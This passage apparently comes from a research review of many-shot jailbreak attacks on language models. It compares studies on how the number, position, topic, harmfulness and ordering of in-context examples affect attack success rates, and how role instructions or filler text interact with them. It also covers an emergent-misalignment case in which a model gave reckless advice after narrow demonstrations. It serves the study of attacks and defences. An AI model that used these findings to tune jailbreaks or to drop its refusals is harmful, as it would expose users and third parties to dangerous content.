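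This estimate is crude, and a simple tally does not explain why Vicuna's first refusal had a much larger effect than its second. Still, it suggests that refusals remained effective in the longer prompt. The attacker had simply added many more examples, and Anil and colleagues considered it impractical for a defender to keep matching them.

Position seems to matter more than number. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, the same refusal lowered the attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 63.5% to 58% when placed at the start of the prompt, to 42.5% in the middle of the harmful examples, and to 4.2% after the target request. Both earlier experiments had used the weakest position, the start of the prompt. However, placing a refusal after the target request changes the text immediately before the model's answer as well as the balance of examples, so the fall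 from 63.5% to 4.2% doesn't measure the weight of one example.

Anil and colleagues found that written warnings worked better than refusals as a defense. They put one warning before the harmful examples and another after the target request, and the attack's success rate fell to 2%. They used both warnings together, so it is unclear how much each contributed, but the result is consistent with text near the end of a prompt having the most influence.

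### Results on newer models

Plain many-shot attacks now do poorly against some large models. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* reports success rates of about 10% against GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro without any added defence. Rates against Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 reached 11% and 12% with 256 examples and were still rising. These low rates don't show general robustness, because an attack that escalates gradually over a conversation succeeded against GPT-4o on every AdvBench request.

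The effect of harmful examples varies across open models. Dai and Patel used up to 128 examples and found that a larger share of harmful ones raised compliance in Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B but barely changed it in GPT-OSS-20B. Orgad and colleagues tested prompts with up to 256 examples and found that harmfulness rose with the number of examples in their unmodified models. Copying alone does not explain this rise, because they used a stricter score that depends on whether the reply answers the actual request. An ordinary harmfulness judge may count material that a confused model has copied from the examples.

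More recent proprietary models resist the original attack, but variants that add something to the examples still work, so the models are evidently still sensitive to examples. In the text attacks by Zhang and colleagues, the success rate on GPT-5.4 rose from 11% with no examples to 29% with four, 36% with eight and 47% with 12. On Gemini 3.5 it rose from 19% to 51%. Some attacks succeeded without any examples, so the adversarial changes to the input contributed to these rates, but the increase came with the examples. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a few-shot attack on GPT-5.4 whose success rate rose from 0% with no harmful examples to 94% with five. One example was enough for easier requests, while harder ones needed all five.

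### Whether the rise is gradual or abrupt

GPT-4's rate rose abruptly from 1% to 46% between five and ten examples, while Claude 2.0's rates climbed slowly over a much longer range. The two-mode Bayesian model can produce such a jump from steady learning, even in its simplest version, where each harmful example multiplies the odds of the harmful mode by the same factor.

GPT-4's results fit this quite well. Between five and ten examples, the odds of a successful attack grew by a factor of about 2.4 per example. If the harmful mode succeeds only 81% of the time, the curve through those two points predicts 80% at 15 examples, close to the 79% that Wei and colleagues measured. But a curve with three adjustable numbers can easily fit so few points.

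Claude 2.0 does not fit the simple version. In the deception category, each example between 16 and 32 raised the odds by about 8%. Between 64 and 128, each raised them by only about 0.9%. Later examples must therefore add much less evidence than earlier ones. The term that Zhang and colleagues subtract for overlapping pairs of examples allows for this, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of examples. If the average overlap stayed constant, the subtraction would eventually outweigh the evidence and success would fall. Claude 2.0's rates were still rising at 205 examples. (In some smaller open models, success does fall after about 64.)

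A gradual average can also hide abrupt changes in individual requests. Suppose each example slightly raises the level of harm that a model will tolerate. The model would then answer a mild request after a few examples and a serious one after many, so the average over a varied test set would rise smoothly even if the response to each request changed abruptly from refusal to compliance. The difference between easy and hard requests in *Involuntary In-Context Learning* fits this explanation. So does the table for Claude 2.0, where violent and hateful requests lagged behind deception at every length, although the examples also differed between those categories. The simplest version of the account in which examples switch the model to a single harmful mode does not predict this lag, because the switch should affect all requests at once. To explain the lag, one would have to assume that some requests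 often fail even in the harmful mode.

These results don't show whether the demonstrations teach general compliance or only permission to answer similar requests, because most of the experiments drew their examples from the same pool as the target requests.

The evidence suggests that prompt length isn't the whole explanation. Vicuna reached 87% with ten examples in a window of 4,096 tokens, so the attack doesn't depend on a very long prompt. Length is an even weaker explanation for the insult experiments. A long prompt might weaken a model's tendency to refuse, but a model has no reason to refuse a question about guitars, so Claude 2.0 must have picked up the abuse from the examples.

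## Whether examples from one harm category unlock another

Dai and Patel took their examples and target requests from separate datasets but did not control for the category of harm. The main test of mismatched topics is still the one Anil and colleagues ran on Claude 2.0. They ran it because an attacker who wants help with a biological weapon but lacks the information cannot write examples in which an assistant provides it. The attack would be useless to that person unless examples on other subjects also worked.

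### From discrimination to deception

The attack succeeded on 73% of requests about deception when it used 205 examples that were also about deception. It failed on these requests when the examples were only about discrimination. A mix of examples from every category except deception worked about as well as the matching examples.

The 205 discrimination examples unlocked 68% of requests about discrimination, so they were not simply weak. Deception had the highest success rate of the four categories at that length, so it was not an unusually hard target. These results make it less likely that the discrimination examples had a general effect too small to unlock deception requests. Such an effect remains possible, because Anil and colleagues reported only success rates for the mismatched examples.

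They also published no error bars, saying that they were describing trends. But their percentages for matched examples are all multiples of 1/256, which implies 256 target requests for each figure. If the mismatch test used as many, sampling error would be about six percentage points either way, far too small to explain the difference between the two mismatched sets.

In an appendix, Anil and colleagues made each of the four categories the target in turn and took the examples from the other three. The attack became weaker in most categories, although its success rate still rose steadily as they added examples. Deception, the category they chose for the main text, was evidently one of the exceptions. In the paper's checklist, they say one of the attack's two main limitations is that it is "occasionally not robust" to differences between the examples and the final request.

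The steady rise in every category is hard to explain if examples only make their own kind of request acceptable. There is much less evidence that narrow examples fail. The main text says that the pattern holds for most categories and cites the appendix, but the appendix reports only tests of mixtures. With four categories, there are 12 ways to pair examples from one category with a request from another, and Anil and colleagues reported a result for only one of them.

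### Variety, closeness and the form of the answer

Anil and colleagues concluded that examples transfer to a new category if they are varied enough. They suggested that a set that is long and varied enough might work as a "universal" jailbreak. But the mixture that worked differed from the discrimination examples in other ways besides variety.

The mixture probably also contained material closer to deception. The published sample answer for illegal goods and services, on human trafficking, involves forged identity documents and deceptive recruitment. The sample for fraud involves impersonating a patient to get medical records, though it is unclear whether the mixture included fraud, because the dataset description lists fraud where the results list discrimination instead. If the examples closest to deception caused most of the effect, a single well-chosen category might have been enough to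 unlock the target.

Separating the two explanations takes four kinds of example set, and the experiment covered two:

| | One category | Several categories |
|---|---|---|
| All distant from the target | Failed (discrimination only) | Not tested |
| At least one close to the target | Not tested | Matched the baseline (all except deception) |

The top-right cell matters most for the Bayesian account of in-context learning. Under that account, variety should help even when every category is distant from the target. If only closeness matters, examples from several distant categories should fail, just as examples from discrimination did.

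The form of the answers may also matter. Anil and colleagues published one randomly chosen request from each category. The discrimination request asks for an argument that women are unsuited to leadership, and the answer is an essay. The others, including the one about deception, ask how to do something, and the answers are numbered steps. One sample per category is weak evidence, but if these are typical, the discrimination examples differed from the targets in task as well as subject. A model could learn from them to argue for prejudiced claims without learning to answer requests for instructions. Researchers could test this by comparing requests for arguments with requests for instructions within each category.

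### Matching the target's category on HarmBench

Part of Anil's team used HarmBench to measure how much examples help when they do match the target. They used 200 standard requests in six categories, including cybercrime, harassment and misinformation. The examples were harmful replies that HarmBench's creators had already collected from 18 models. GPT-4 judged the results. Its verdicts had agreed with HarmBench's labels on 91% of 200,000 earlier replies.

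The team chose examples at random from all six categories in the standard version and only from the target's category in the other. Matching the category appeared to raise the success rate, especially with few examples, but the team judged that it "neither makes nor breaks the attack".

This comparison is a much weaker test of mismatch than the one with deception, because the random sets included examples from the target's own category. If the categories were equal in size, a random set of 128 would contain about 21 such examples. The small benefit from replacing the other 107 with matching ones could mean either that examples from other categories work almost as well or that 21 matching examples are nearly enough.

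Repetition may also have made the matched sets less effective. HarmBench averages about 33 standard requests per category, so a set of 128 examples from one category has to use each request about four times, and a repeated example may add less than a new one. This could also explain why matching helped most with few examples, when the team needed little or no repetition.

The categories with the lowest success rates also had the fewest requests, so they appeared least often among the randomly chosen examples. Anil and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that Claude 2.0 was more robust in those categories. Their warning is sensible, but they assume that examples from the target's own category raise the success rate more than others do. If demonstrations taught completely general compliance, a category's share of the examples would not affect its success rate.

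Anil and colleagues say in their main text that the HarmBench experiments confirmed the importance of variety, but their appendix gives little support for this. In the appendix's comparison, the narrower examples worked better. This is compatible with the deception result only because those examples matched their targets.

### Six single-topic sets

Kim and colleagues compared topics on a larger scale and found no consistent advantage in mixing them. They used GPT-4o to sort harmful exchanges by topic and built six single-topic sets covering adult content, crime, cybersecurity, psychological harm, discrimination and privacy. They compared these with a mixed set, using Llama and Qwen models of different sizes. Every set, including the mixed one, filled a context of about 128,000 tokens.

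The team tested every set of examples on the same 50 target requests. They chose these by removing any request that Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 or GPT-4o would answer without examples. They ran each test five times, with the examples in a different order each time, and GPT-4o judged the replies.

At full length, three of the six main models rarely gave harmful answers whatever the topic, with success rates of 8% or less. The other three gave these results:

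| Examples | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 87% | 14% | 85% |
| Adult content | 89% | 57% | 78% |
| Crime | 84% | 63% | 100% |
| Cybersecurity | 96% | 68% | 98% |
| Discrimination | 73% | 32% | 43% |
| Privacy | 85% | 64% | 89% |
| Psychological harm | 46% | 72% | 99% |

The mixed set did not do best on any of these models. Topic still mattered, though no set was consistently the most effective. On Llama-3.1-70B, the success rates for crime and discrimination examples differed by 57 points. The ranking also changed with the number of examples. On Qwen2.5-14B, a single discrimination example produced a success rate of 90%, the highest for any topic, while the full set of discrimination examples produced the lowest rate of the six.

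Discrimination was the weakest topic at full length on two of the three models and the second weakest on the third, which is consistent with its failure on Claude 2.0. Discrimination examples may transfer unusually poorly to other categories, in which case Anil's test is weaker evidence about narrow examples in general.

The comparison between mixed and single-topic sets is imperfect because the sets also differed in the number and length of their examples. The mixed set had 512 examples of about 250 tokens each, while the single-topic sets each fit between 804 and 1,022 shorter examples into the same space. If the number of examples matters as well as the length of the prompt, the extra examples in the single-topic sets could have offset a benefit from variety in the mixed set.

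### Whether the single-topic results show transfer

Kim and colleagues did not break down their results by target topic, so each success rate combines matched and mismatched requests. Even so, some mismatched requests must have succeeded. On Llama-3.1-70B, the cybersecurity set and the psychological harm set each unlocked at least 98% of the 50 targets. Their scheme assigns each item only one topic, so the two topics cannot each cover more than half the targets. So for at least one of these sets, at least half the targets were mismatched, and nearly all of those succeeded.

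It is less clear that the examples were responsible. All of these runs began with the malicious role instruction, which said that the model's safety rules no longer applied. Without any examples, this instruction raised the success rate on Qwen2.5-14B from 0% to 36%. The rate was 79% with one example from the mixed set, but only 14% with all 512.

A model that answers a request about fraud after being shown cybersecurity examples may simply be following the instruction, which is a serious problem for a test of transfer.

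With a harmless instruction, the mixed set still reached 92% on Qwen2.5-7B and 78% on Llama-3.1-70B at full length, so the role instruction was not essential in those cases. At half that length or less, no model exceeded 10%. Kim and colleagues did not report the six topics separately under the harmless instruction. Harmless text could also produce high rates in very long prompts, so success at full length may not depend on what the examples were about.

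### Why the two studies disagree

Kim and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the source of the examples. They took theirs from public datasets, while Anil and colleagues generated new ones with a model that had no harmlessness training. If the attack depends on harmful material that a model has not seen, familiar examples might have little effect however varied they are.

The suggestion is plausible, but neither team tested it by comparing new and public examples on the same model. The contrast is also not clear-cut, because some of the datasets behind the single-topic sets contained only requests, and Kim and colleagues had an uncensored model write the answers. The mixed set appears to have used only existing answers. If new material makes examples more effective, these new answers would have favoured the single-topic sets in Kim and colleagues' comparison and could have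 hidden an advantage for variety.

A simpler explanation is that the two studies measured different things. Anil and colleagues tested whether variety helps when the examples leave out the target's category. In Kim's study, the targets covered a range of harms, so a single-topic set could give a few targets many matching examples, while the mixed set could give most targets some. Variety could therefore be vital in Anil's study but make little difference in Kim's, where the role instruction would make it matter even less.

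### Variety in short prompts

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of variety without using very long prompts. Their results suggest that they always used eight examples, taken from one, two, four or eight categories. In text attacks, the success rate rose by 13 to 17 percentage points from one category to eight on all seven models, not only on GPT-5.4.

The success rates with a single category are better evidence of transfer than this rise, which may come partly from including the target's own category. The paper does not specify whether the single category was the target's own, but both possibilities suggest some transfer. If it always was, spreading the examples over eight categories replaced seven of the eight matching examples with mismatched ones, and the attack succeeded more often, so the mismatched examples must have helped.

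Now suppose that the researchers chose the category without regard to the target. If there were at least eight equally common categories, no more than about one target in eight would match. Without examples, the text attack on GPT-5.4 succeeded 10.8% of the time. If examples worked only within their own category, the highest possible average would be:

(7/8 × 10.8%) + (1/8 × 100%) ≈ 22%

The measured rate was 26%. Five of the other six models also exceeded their ceilings, mostly by a wider margin, and only Gemini 3.5 stayed below its ceiling. So examples from one category seem to have raised the success rate for requests in others.

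This argument would fail if the targets were concentrated in a few categories. It also doesn't show what transferred, since the adversarial changes to the input may themselves weaken refusal across categories. The results are therefore better evidence that the effect isn't strictly limited to one category than that the model is generally willing to comply.

### Narrow examples and broad misalignment

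Emergent misalignment is a different kind of transfer, in which a model adapts to one narrow kind of bad behaviour and then behaves badly on unrelated subjects. Researchers first observed it after fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights. Afonin and colleagues later reported that examples in a prompt could produce it too. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined when this happens.

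Researchers gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight examples of an assistant giving reckless advice about either money or extreme sports, then asked it 64 questions from a standard test of broad misalignment. Claude Opus 4.8 scored the answers, and an answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment. They repeated this with ten separate sets of examples for each subject.

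In the control condition, Gemini read the same advice presented as extracts from documents, and fewer than 1% of its answers were misaligned. The rate was 30 percentage points higher after the financial demonstrations than after the financial documents, and 31.6 points higher for sports. In one case, a user asked about loneliness after moving abroad. Gemini advised cutting off existing sources of support when it had seen the demonstrations, but suggested learning the language gradually and getting to know people when it had read the documents.

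Some of the 64 questions concerned money or physical risk, so Liu and colleagues also analysed a stricter set of 35 that excluded anything close to finance, danger, medicine, crime or acute vulnerability. On these, 29% of answers were still misaligned after the financial demonstrations and 31% after the sports ones. This analysis separated the demonstration topics from the test questions more carefully than any of the jailbreak studies did. It shows that just eight examples on one subject, with little variety, can change a capable model's behaviour on distant subjects.

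But Liu and colleagues measured answers to harmless questions, so Gemini did not have to overcome a refusal to give bad advice about loneliness. A model could learn to be reckless from such examples and still refuse to help with a crime. The examples also differ from ordinary harmful demonstrations in that they teach a bad way of giving advice, much as the abusive replies in Anil's insult dataset teach rudeness. The finding therefore supports broad learning from narrow examples, but it does not establish that models learn a general disposition to comply.

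Further tests showed that the bad advice had an effect only when the prompt presented it as behaviour to continue. Gemini was unaffected when the same questions and answers were labelled as negative examples. Adding an instruction to continue in the same style raised the misalignment rate for the financial documents from 0% to 68%, but the same kind of instruction had no such effect with safe advice of similar length. These results count against any explanation based only on the amount of harmful material in a prompt, although they don't identify the process inside the model. Liu and colleagues note that ordinary instruction-following would predict much the same pattern.

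The effect also depended heavily on the model. Grok 4.1 showed a smaller gap between demonstrations and documents, about 11 points for finance, while GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no gap. In open Qwen and Mistral models, demonstrations had no consistent advantage even with 128 examples, and most of these models refused or became incoherent. In Gemini, the financial effect was strongest with two to eight examples and weakened in longer prompts as refusals became more common, which is the opposite of what usually happens in many-shot jailbreaking.

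Gemini generalised from eight examples about money to unrelated questions, but Claude 2.0 did not generalise from discrimination to deception. The difference could come from the models, the examples or the behaviour tested. Nobody seems to have given one model the same narrow examples and measured both its advice on harmless questions and its answers to harmful requests.

### The missing experiment

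None of these studies tests examples from every harm category against target requests from every category, including their own, under equal conditions. Doing so with four categories would require 16 combinations. With 256 target requests per combination, as in Anil's matched tests, that would mean 4,096 replies at each prompt length.

The researchers would have to keep the number of examples, the total number of tokens and the form of the answers constant. They could fix the form by using only requests for methods in one run and only requests for arguments in a second. No prompt should repeat a request or include a role instruction before the examples. The researchers would also need each model's success rate without examples and after unrelated text of equal length.

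A simple statistical model could then separate the influences that the existing experiments mix together. Let pᵢⱼ be the success rate when examples from category i precede a target from category j:

log(pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)) = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + m·[i = j] + c·sᵢⱼ

Here μ is an overall level, aᵢ is the strength of the source category, and bⱼ is how easily the model answers requests in the target category. The term in square brackets is 1 when the two categories match and 0 otherwise, so m measures the benefit of an exact match. People would rate the similarity between different categories, sᵢⱼ, before seeing any results. It is 0 for exact matches, and c measures how much similarity helps.

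If demonstrations teach general compliance, mismatched examples should raise the success rate well above both controls, and m and c should be close to zero. If demonstrations make only one kind of request acceptable, m should be large and mismatched examples should add nothing. A large c would suggest an intermediate effect, where examples help with requests that resemble them. Testing sets that combine several close or several distant categories would complete the comparison between variety and closeness.

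The closest existing design is in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026), which studies models that take images as well as text. For each of five harm categories, it estimated a direction in LLaVA-1.5-7B's internal activity that separated successful jailbreaks from refusals, then used that direction to defend against attacks in the other four. With the self-harm direction, attacks still succeeded 3.8% of the time for animal harm but 24.6% of the time for financial harm, so testing only one pair of categories could be misleading. The study doesn't involve demonstrations, and it omits pairs in which the source and target categories match, so it can't show how much an exact match adds.

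The researchers should also measure the negative log-likelihood, which could reveal a general effect too weak to produce harmful answers. When the examples matched the targets, Anil and colleagues found similar slopes in all four categories. If discrimination examples also lowered the negative log-likelihood of answers about deception with a similar slope, but from a higher starting point, the effect would be general but need more examples to produce harmful answers. If the negative log-likelihood of those answers didn't change, the effect would be confined to discrimination. The researchers would also need to rule out imitation of style by checking that harmless answers written in the same form did not become more probable by the same amount.

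## Whether harmless or meaningless examples do the same work

Harmless examples can show whether a model has learned to comply with everything or only with harmful requests. If it has learned to comply with everything, a prompt full of ordinary helpful answers should weaken refusal as much as a prompt full of harmful ones.

Dai and Patel tested this prediction on four open models, and it clearly failed on three. A year earlier, Kim and colleagues had reported nearly the opposite result, that harmless and even meaningless text often worked as well as harmful examples, or better. Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B, so differences between models can't fully explain the disagreement.

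### Replacing harmful examples with harmless ones

Dai and Patel fixed the total number of examples at 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 and varied the share that were harmful: none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all. The harmful requests came from RedTeam-2K, a general collection, and the benign ones mostly from UltraChat, a set of everyday requests. A version of GPT-OSS-20B with its refusals disabled wrote the answers to both kinds, so they shared a style. The 1,404 target requests came from three other datasets. Each model received every target twice, with different examples each time, which gave 2,808 replies per condition.

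A chi-squared test of the total-count hypothesis compares the numbers of compliant replies and refusals in each of the five groups with the numbers expected if the harmful share made no difference:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

Suppose a model complied with 20%, 25%, 30%, 35% and 40% of requests as the harmful share rose. The overall rate would be 30%, so if the harmful share had no effect, each group would be expected to contain about 842 compliant replies. χ² would be about 334. Dai and Patel ran six tests per model, one for each total, so they lowered the significance threshold to p = 0.0083. With five groups, the χ² needed to reach that threshold is about 13.7.

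Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B all passed the threshold at every total number of examples, usually by a very wide margin. For Llama with 32 examples, the p-value was about 10⁻¹⁸⁰. The three models' compliance generally rose with the share of harmful examples.

Such tiny p-values come partly from the large sample. If a model complies about 10% of the time, a spread of less than three percentage points across the five groups is enough for a significant result. Llama's compliance rates show more directly what is wrong with the total-count hypothesis. With 64 examples, its compliance differed from its rate without examples as follows:

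| Harmful examples | Benign examples | Change from no examples |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 48 | −10.5 points |
| 32 | 32 | +7.0 points |
| 48 | 16 | +17.0 points |

The assistant did what the user asked in all 64 examples. Yet when only a quarter of them were harmful, Llama refused more often than it did with no examples. If the examples had simply taught it to comply, it would not have refused more often.

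Harmful and everyday requests differ in more than harmfulness, so Dai and Patel repeated the tests with two other benign sets. One came from OR-Bench, which contains harmless requests that sound unsafe. For the other, a model rewrote the harmful requests as innocent ones with much the same sentence structure. The results for Llama, OLMo and Gemma hardly changed. Across the three benign sets, 53 of the 54 tests on these models were significant. The exception was OLMo with four examples and OR-Bench requests. The models were therefore responding mainly to the harmfulness of the examples, not their style or length.

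### GPT-OSS-20B

The compliance rate of the fourth model, GPT-OSS-20B, stayed low whatever the mixture of examples. With UltraChat examples, the results were still significant at four of the six totals, and Dai and Patel conclude that this model too distinguishes harmful from benign examples.

The evidence for that is weak. When the benign examples were rewritten versions of the harmful ones, none of the six tests showed a significant difference, even with 128 examples. The differences in the UltraChat tests may therefore come from style or subject matter. The lack of a difference doesn't support the total-count hypothesis either, because a model unaffected by any demonstrations would also show no difference between harmful and benign ones.

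Dai and Patel suggest that OpenAI trained the model to resist many-shot attacks, though they have no direct evidence of this. Unfamiliar writing is unlikely to explain the model's resistance, since a modified copy of the same model wrote the answers in the examples.

### How far benign examples change the odds

To test the harmful-count hypothesis, Dai and Patel used 8, 16 or 32 harmful examples, added varying numbers of benign ones, and fitted a logistic regression:

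log(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁ log(N_h + 1) + β₂ log(N_b + 1)

P is the probability of compliance, and N_h and N_b are the numbers of harmful and benign examples. The hypothesis requires β₂ to be zero. A negative value means dilution, and a positive one means amplification.

Going from no benign examples to 31 raises N_b + 1 from 1 to 32, which multiplies the odds of compliance by 32 to the power of the coefficient β₂ (with natural logarithms in the regression). For Llama, β₂ was −0.178, so the odds are multiplied by 0.54. If Llama complied 40% of the time with no benign examples, adding 31 would lower its odds of compliance from 0.67 to 0.36 and its compliance rate to about 26%.

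| Model | β₂ | Effect of 31 benign examples on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.178 | × 0.54 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.201 | × 0.50 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | −0.012 (not significant) | × 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.032 | × 1.12 |

Only OLMo's results fit the harmful-count hypothesis. The amplification in GPT-OSS-20B is statistically significant (p = 0.011) but very small. If compliance started at 10%, 31 benign examples would raise it to about 11%.

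Dai and Patel think benign examples remind Llama and Gemma of their role as helpful and harmless assistants. A simpler possibility is that these models respond to something like the average of the examples, as in Anil and colleagues' simplified model of in-context learning. Benign examples would then weaken the attack by lowering the average, even if they gave the models no information about the assistant's character.

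Zhang and colleagues also found that attacks using eight examples succeeded more often when more of the examples were harmful. In their text attacks, adding four benign examples to four harmful ones lowered the success rate on every model, from 29.2% to 28.6% on GPT-5.4 and from 37.6% to 30.1% on Gemini 3.5.

Zhang and colleagues count refusals as benign, so some of the added examples may have been refusals. That could explain why the examples strengthened refusal, although the result looks like dilution. The attacks also relied on adversarial changes to the input, which Dai and Patel did not use.

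Dai and Patel's results are evidence against the idea that demonstrations teach compliance with any request, at least in Llama, OLMo and Gemma. The experiments did not control for the category of harm, so they don't show whether the models learned to answer all kinds of harmful requests or only requests like those in the examples. In a general collection such as RedTeam-2K, a larger set of harmful examples will usually include more from the same category as the target request, so compliance would rise with the share of harmful examples in either case.

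### The order of the examples

In these experiments, the benign examples came first and the harmful ones last, next to the target request. Dai and Patel then tried other orders with 32 examples of each kind. All the models except GPT-OSS-20B complied most when the harmful examples came last. Their rates were lower when the two kinds were alternated or shuffled, and lowest when the harmful examples came first, with the benign ones between them and the target. Putting the harmful examples last rather than first raised compliance by about 35 percentage points for Gemma, 19 for Llama and 13 for OLMo. For GPT-OSS-20B, the order changed the rate by no more than two points.

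The result depended on whether any of the harmful examples came near the end. It made almost no difference whether they were at the very beginning or in the middle, with benign ones on both sides.

When 16 of the 64 examples were harmful, Gemma complied 51% of the time if the harmful ones came last and between 22% and 32% of the time in the other orders. It complied 22% of the time without any examples, so in the least effective order the harmful examples had almost no effect. When 48 of the 64 were harmful, Gemma complied slightly more often if they alternated with benign ones than if they came last (72.5% compared with 68.3%), probably because both orders put some harmful examples near the end.

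The regression measured benign examples at the start of the prompt, where examples seem to have the least influence. OLMo's coefficient was close to zero there, but its compliance fell by 13 points when the benign examples moved to the end. The finding that benign examples don't affect OLMo may therefore hold only when they come early.

The fall might occur because benign examples near the target strengthen refusal, or only because they push the harmful examples further from it. Replacing the benign examples with neutral text of the same length would show which, but Dai and Patel did not try this. Zhang and colleagues found some support for the first explanation when they tested a defence that adds five benign examples. It cut the success rate of text attacks on Qwen3-VL-8B from 53% to 36%, and five examples add little distance. The doubt about what counts as benign applies here too.

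### When the distinction appears in training

OLMo's developers released checkpoints from several stages of its training, so Dai and Patel could look for when benign examples stopped mattering. The first checkpoint had gone through supervised fine-tuning on good answers. The next had also gone through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. The final model had then gone through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

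After supervised fine-tuning alone, benign examples made the model more willing to answer harmful requests. The coefficient was +0.092, so 31 benign examples would multiply the odds of compliance by about 1.4. After DPO it was −0.011, which is not significantly different from zero, and it stayed near zero in the final model.

The early checkpoint therefore behaved partly as the general-compliance account predicts, with ordinary helpfulness spreading to harmful requests. But benign examples may have had less effect than harmful ones, which would not fit the strict total-count hypothesis. Dai and Patel suggest that the checkpoint's safety behaviour was still entangled with its general readiness to cooperate, and that DPO separated the two. They acknowledge that they have not shown this in the model's internals.

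The comparison also doesn't show that DPO itself was responsible. A new training stage usually uses new data as well as a new method, and Dai and Patel had checkpoints for only one model.

Other studies give mixed evidence on how well preference training works as safety training, though none of them tested demonstrations. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning with ORPO, another form of preference optimisation. On a standard set of harmful requests, attacks on Gemma-2-9B succeeded about 31% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and never after ORPO. But *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts to train a small Brazilian-Portuguese model with DPO, none of which stopped it from complying with harmful requests. In one attempt, the training scores were nearly perfect, yet the model refused none of 16 new harmful requests. The OLMo result may therefore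 not hold for every model trained with DPO.

### Harmless, repeated and meaningless text

Besides prompts filled with harmful examples, Kim and colleagues tested prompts filled with harmless questions and answers, an equal mixture of harmless and harmful ones, or a single example repeated many times. They also tried essays by the programmer Paul Graham and "Lorem ipsum" (meaningless mock Latin that designers use as filler), both as prose and as questions and answers.

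The table gives success rates for short prompts of about 2,000 tokens (eight examples) and full prompts of about 128,000 tokens. All the prompts began with the malicious role instruction.

| Material in the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B, short | Llama-3.1-70B, short | Llama-3.1-70B, full | Qwen2.5-7B, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 3% | 3% | 10% |
| Harmful examples | 0% | 4% | 85% | 87% |
| Half harmful, half harmless | 16% | 29% | 68% | 50% |
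| Harmless examples | 22% | 90% | 33% | 71% |
| One harmful example, repeated | 13% | 19% | 79% | 4% |
| One harmless example, repeated | 34% | 52% | 85% | 8% |
| Meaningless questions and answers | 40% | 61% | 76% | 10% |
| Essays | 22% | 21% | 15% | 68% |
| Meaningless prose | 14% | 47% | 95% | 18% |

In the short prompts, harmful examples were the least effective on both Llama models. Harmless examples raised the attack success rate on Llama-3.1-70B from 3% to 90%, while harmful ones raised it only to 4%. At full length, harmful examples succeeded 85% of the time on the same model and harmless ones 33%. These figures contradict Kim and colleagues' own conclusion that harmless examples worked better on Llama models at every length. On Qwen2.5-7B, harmful examples worked best and meaningless text had little effect.

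Gemini 1.5 Pro did not fit the pattern either. Its rate rose from 14% to 31% with 512 different harmful examples, but fell from 13% to 3% with one harmless example repeated 512 times.

Even so, some of these results are very hard to explain as learning from demonstrations. The essays and the meaningless prose contain no requests or assistant replies, so they can't teach a model to comply. Yet about 8,000 tokens of essays raised the success rate on Llama-3.1-70B to 91%.

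Length doesn't explain the results much better. On the same model, a single harmless example of around 250 tokens raised the rate from 3% to 83%, but with 128 harmless examples the rate was 1%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the essays worked best at about 8,000 tokens, where the rate reached 44%, and had no effect at full length.

All these prompts included the role instruction. On its own, it rarely worked on the Llama models, possibly because they recognised it as an attack when a harmful request followed immediately. Almost any text in between may have made the attack less obvious, while harmful examples may have made it more obvious. This is speculation, but it would explain why a little innocent material helped so much.

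Kim and colleagues' experiments don't show that harmless or meaningless text weakens refusal by itself. They could have tested this by combining such text with their plain instruction, which only asked the model to be helpful, but they reported results for that instruction only with harmful examples.

Kim and colleagues also tested the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, before any instruction tuning. As ordinary in-context learning would predict, harmful examples led to more harmful answers and harmless examples did not. In the instruction-tuned version, harmful examples were less effective at eliciting harmful answers than in the base model, and harmless ones were more effective. Kim and colleagues suspect that safety training caused both changes. They note that Meta reported using supervised fine-tuning to make Llama 3.1 more resistant to many-shot attacks, so the model may have learned to resist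 long runs of harmful exchanges in particular, which could leave it vulnerable to attacks that look different.

### Why the results conflict

| | Dai and Patel | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction before the examples | None described | Malicious role instruction |
| Longest prompts | 128 examples of up to 2,000 characters each | About 128,000 tokens |
| Judge | WildGuard, which detected refusals | GPT-4o, which labelled replies safe or harmful |
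| Target requests | 1,404, of which the models answered 10–34% without examples | 50, chosen because models refused them without examples |

The role instruction most likely explains the conflict. Dai and Patel measured the effect of the examples alone, while Kim and colleagues measured how different kinds of text affected another jailbreak. Harmless text could help that jailbreak even if it doesn't weaken refusal on its own.

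Prompt length is a poor explanation, because the advantage of harmless examples on Llama-3.1-70B appeared in short prompts, well within the range that Dai and Patel tested, and had reversed by full length. Length may still explain why Kim and colleagues saw high success rates that Dai and Patel did not look for. Dai and Patel's longest prompts were at most about 64,000 tokens, assuming four characters per token. With the plain instruction, the harmful examples in Kim's study hardly worked on any model until the prompt was longer than that.

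The choice of judge probably matters less than the judges' labels suggest. Kim and colleagues told GPT-4o that the requests were almost always harmful and that it should check whether the model had accepted or rejected them, which is close to asking whether the model refused. But the role instruction also told the model to open its replies by announcing that it had dropped its restrictions. A judge checking for acceptance might count such a reply as harmful even if nothing useful followed. This could have inflated the rates for every kind of material, although it wouldn't obviously favour harmless examples over harmful ones.

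The choice of targets could explain why harmful examples did so badly in Kim's study. Llama-3.1-8B already answered a third of Dai and Patel's requests, so their set must have contained many borderline requests that the model could easily be led to answer. Kim and colleagues removed such requests. Their harmful examples never got a harmful answer from this model with the plain instruction, at any length.

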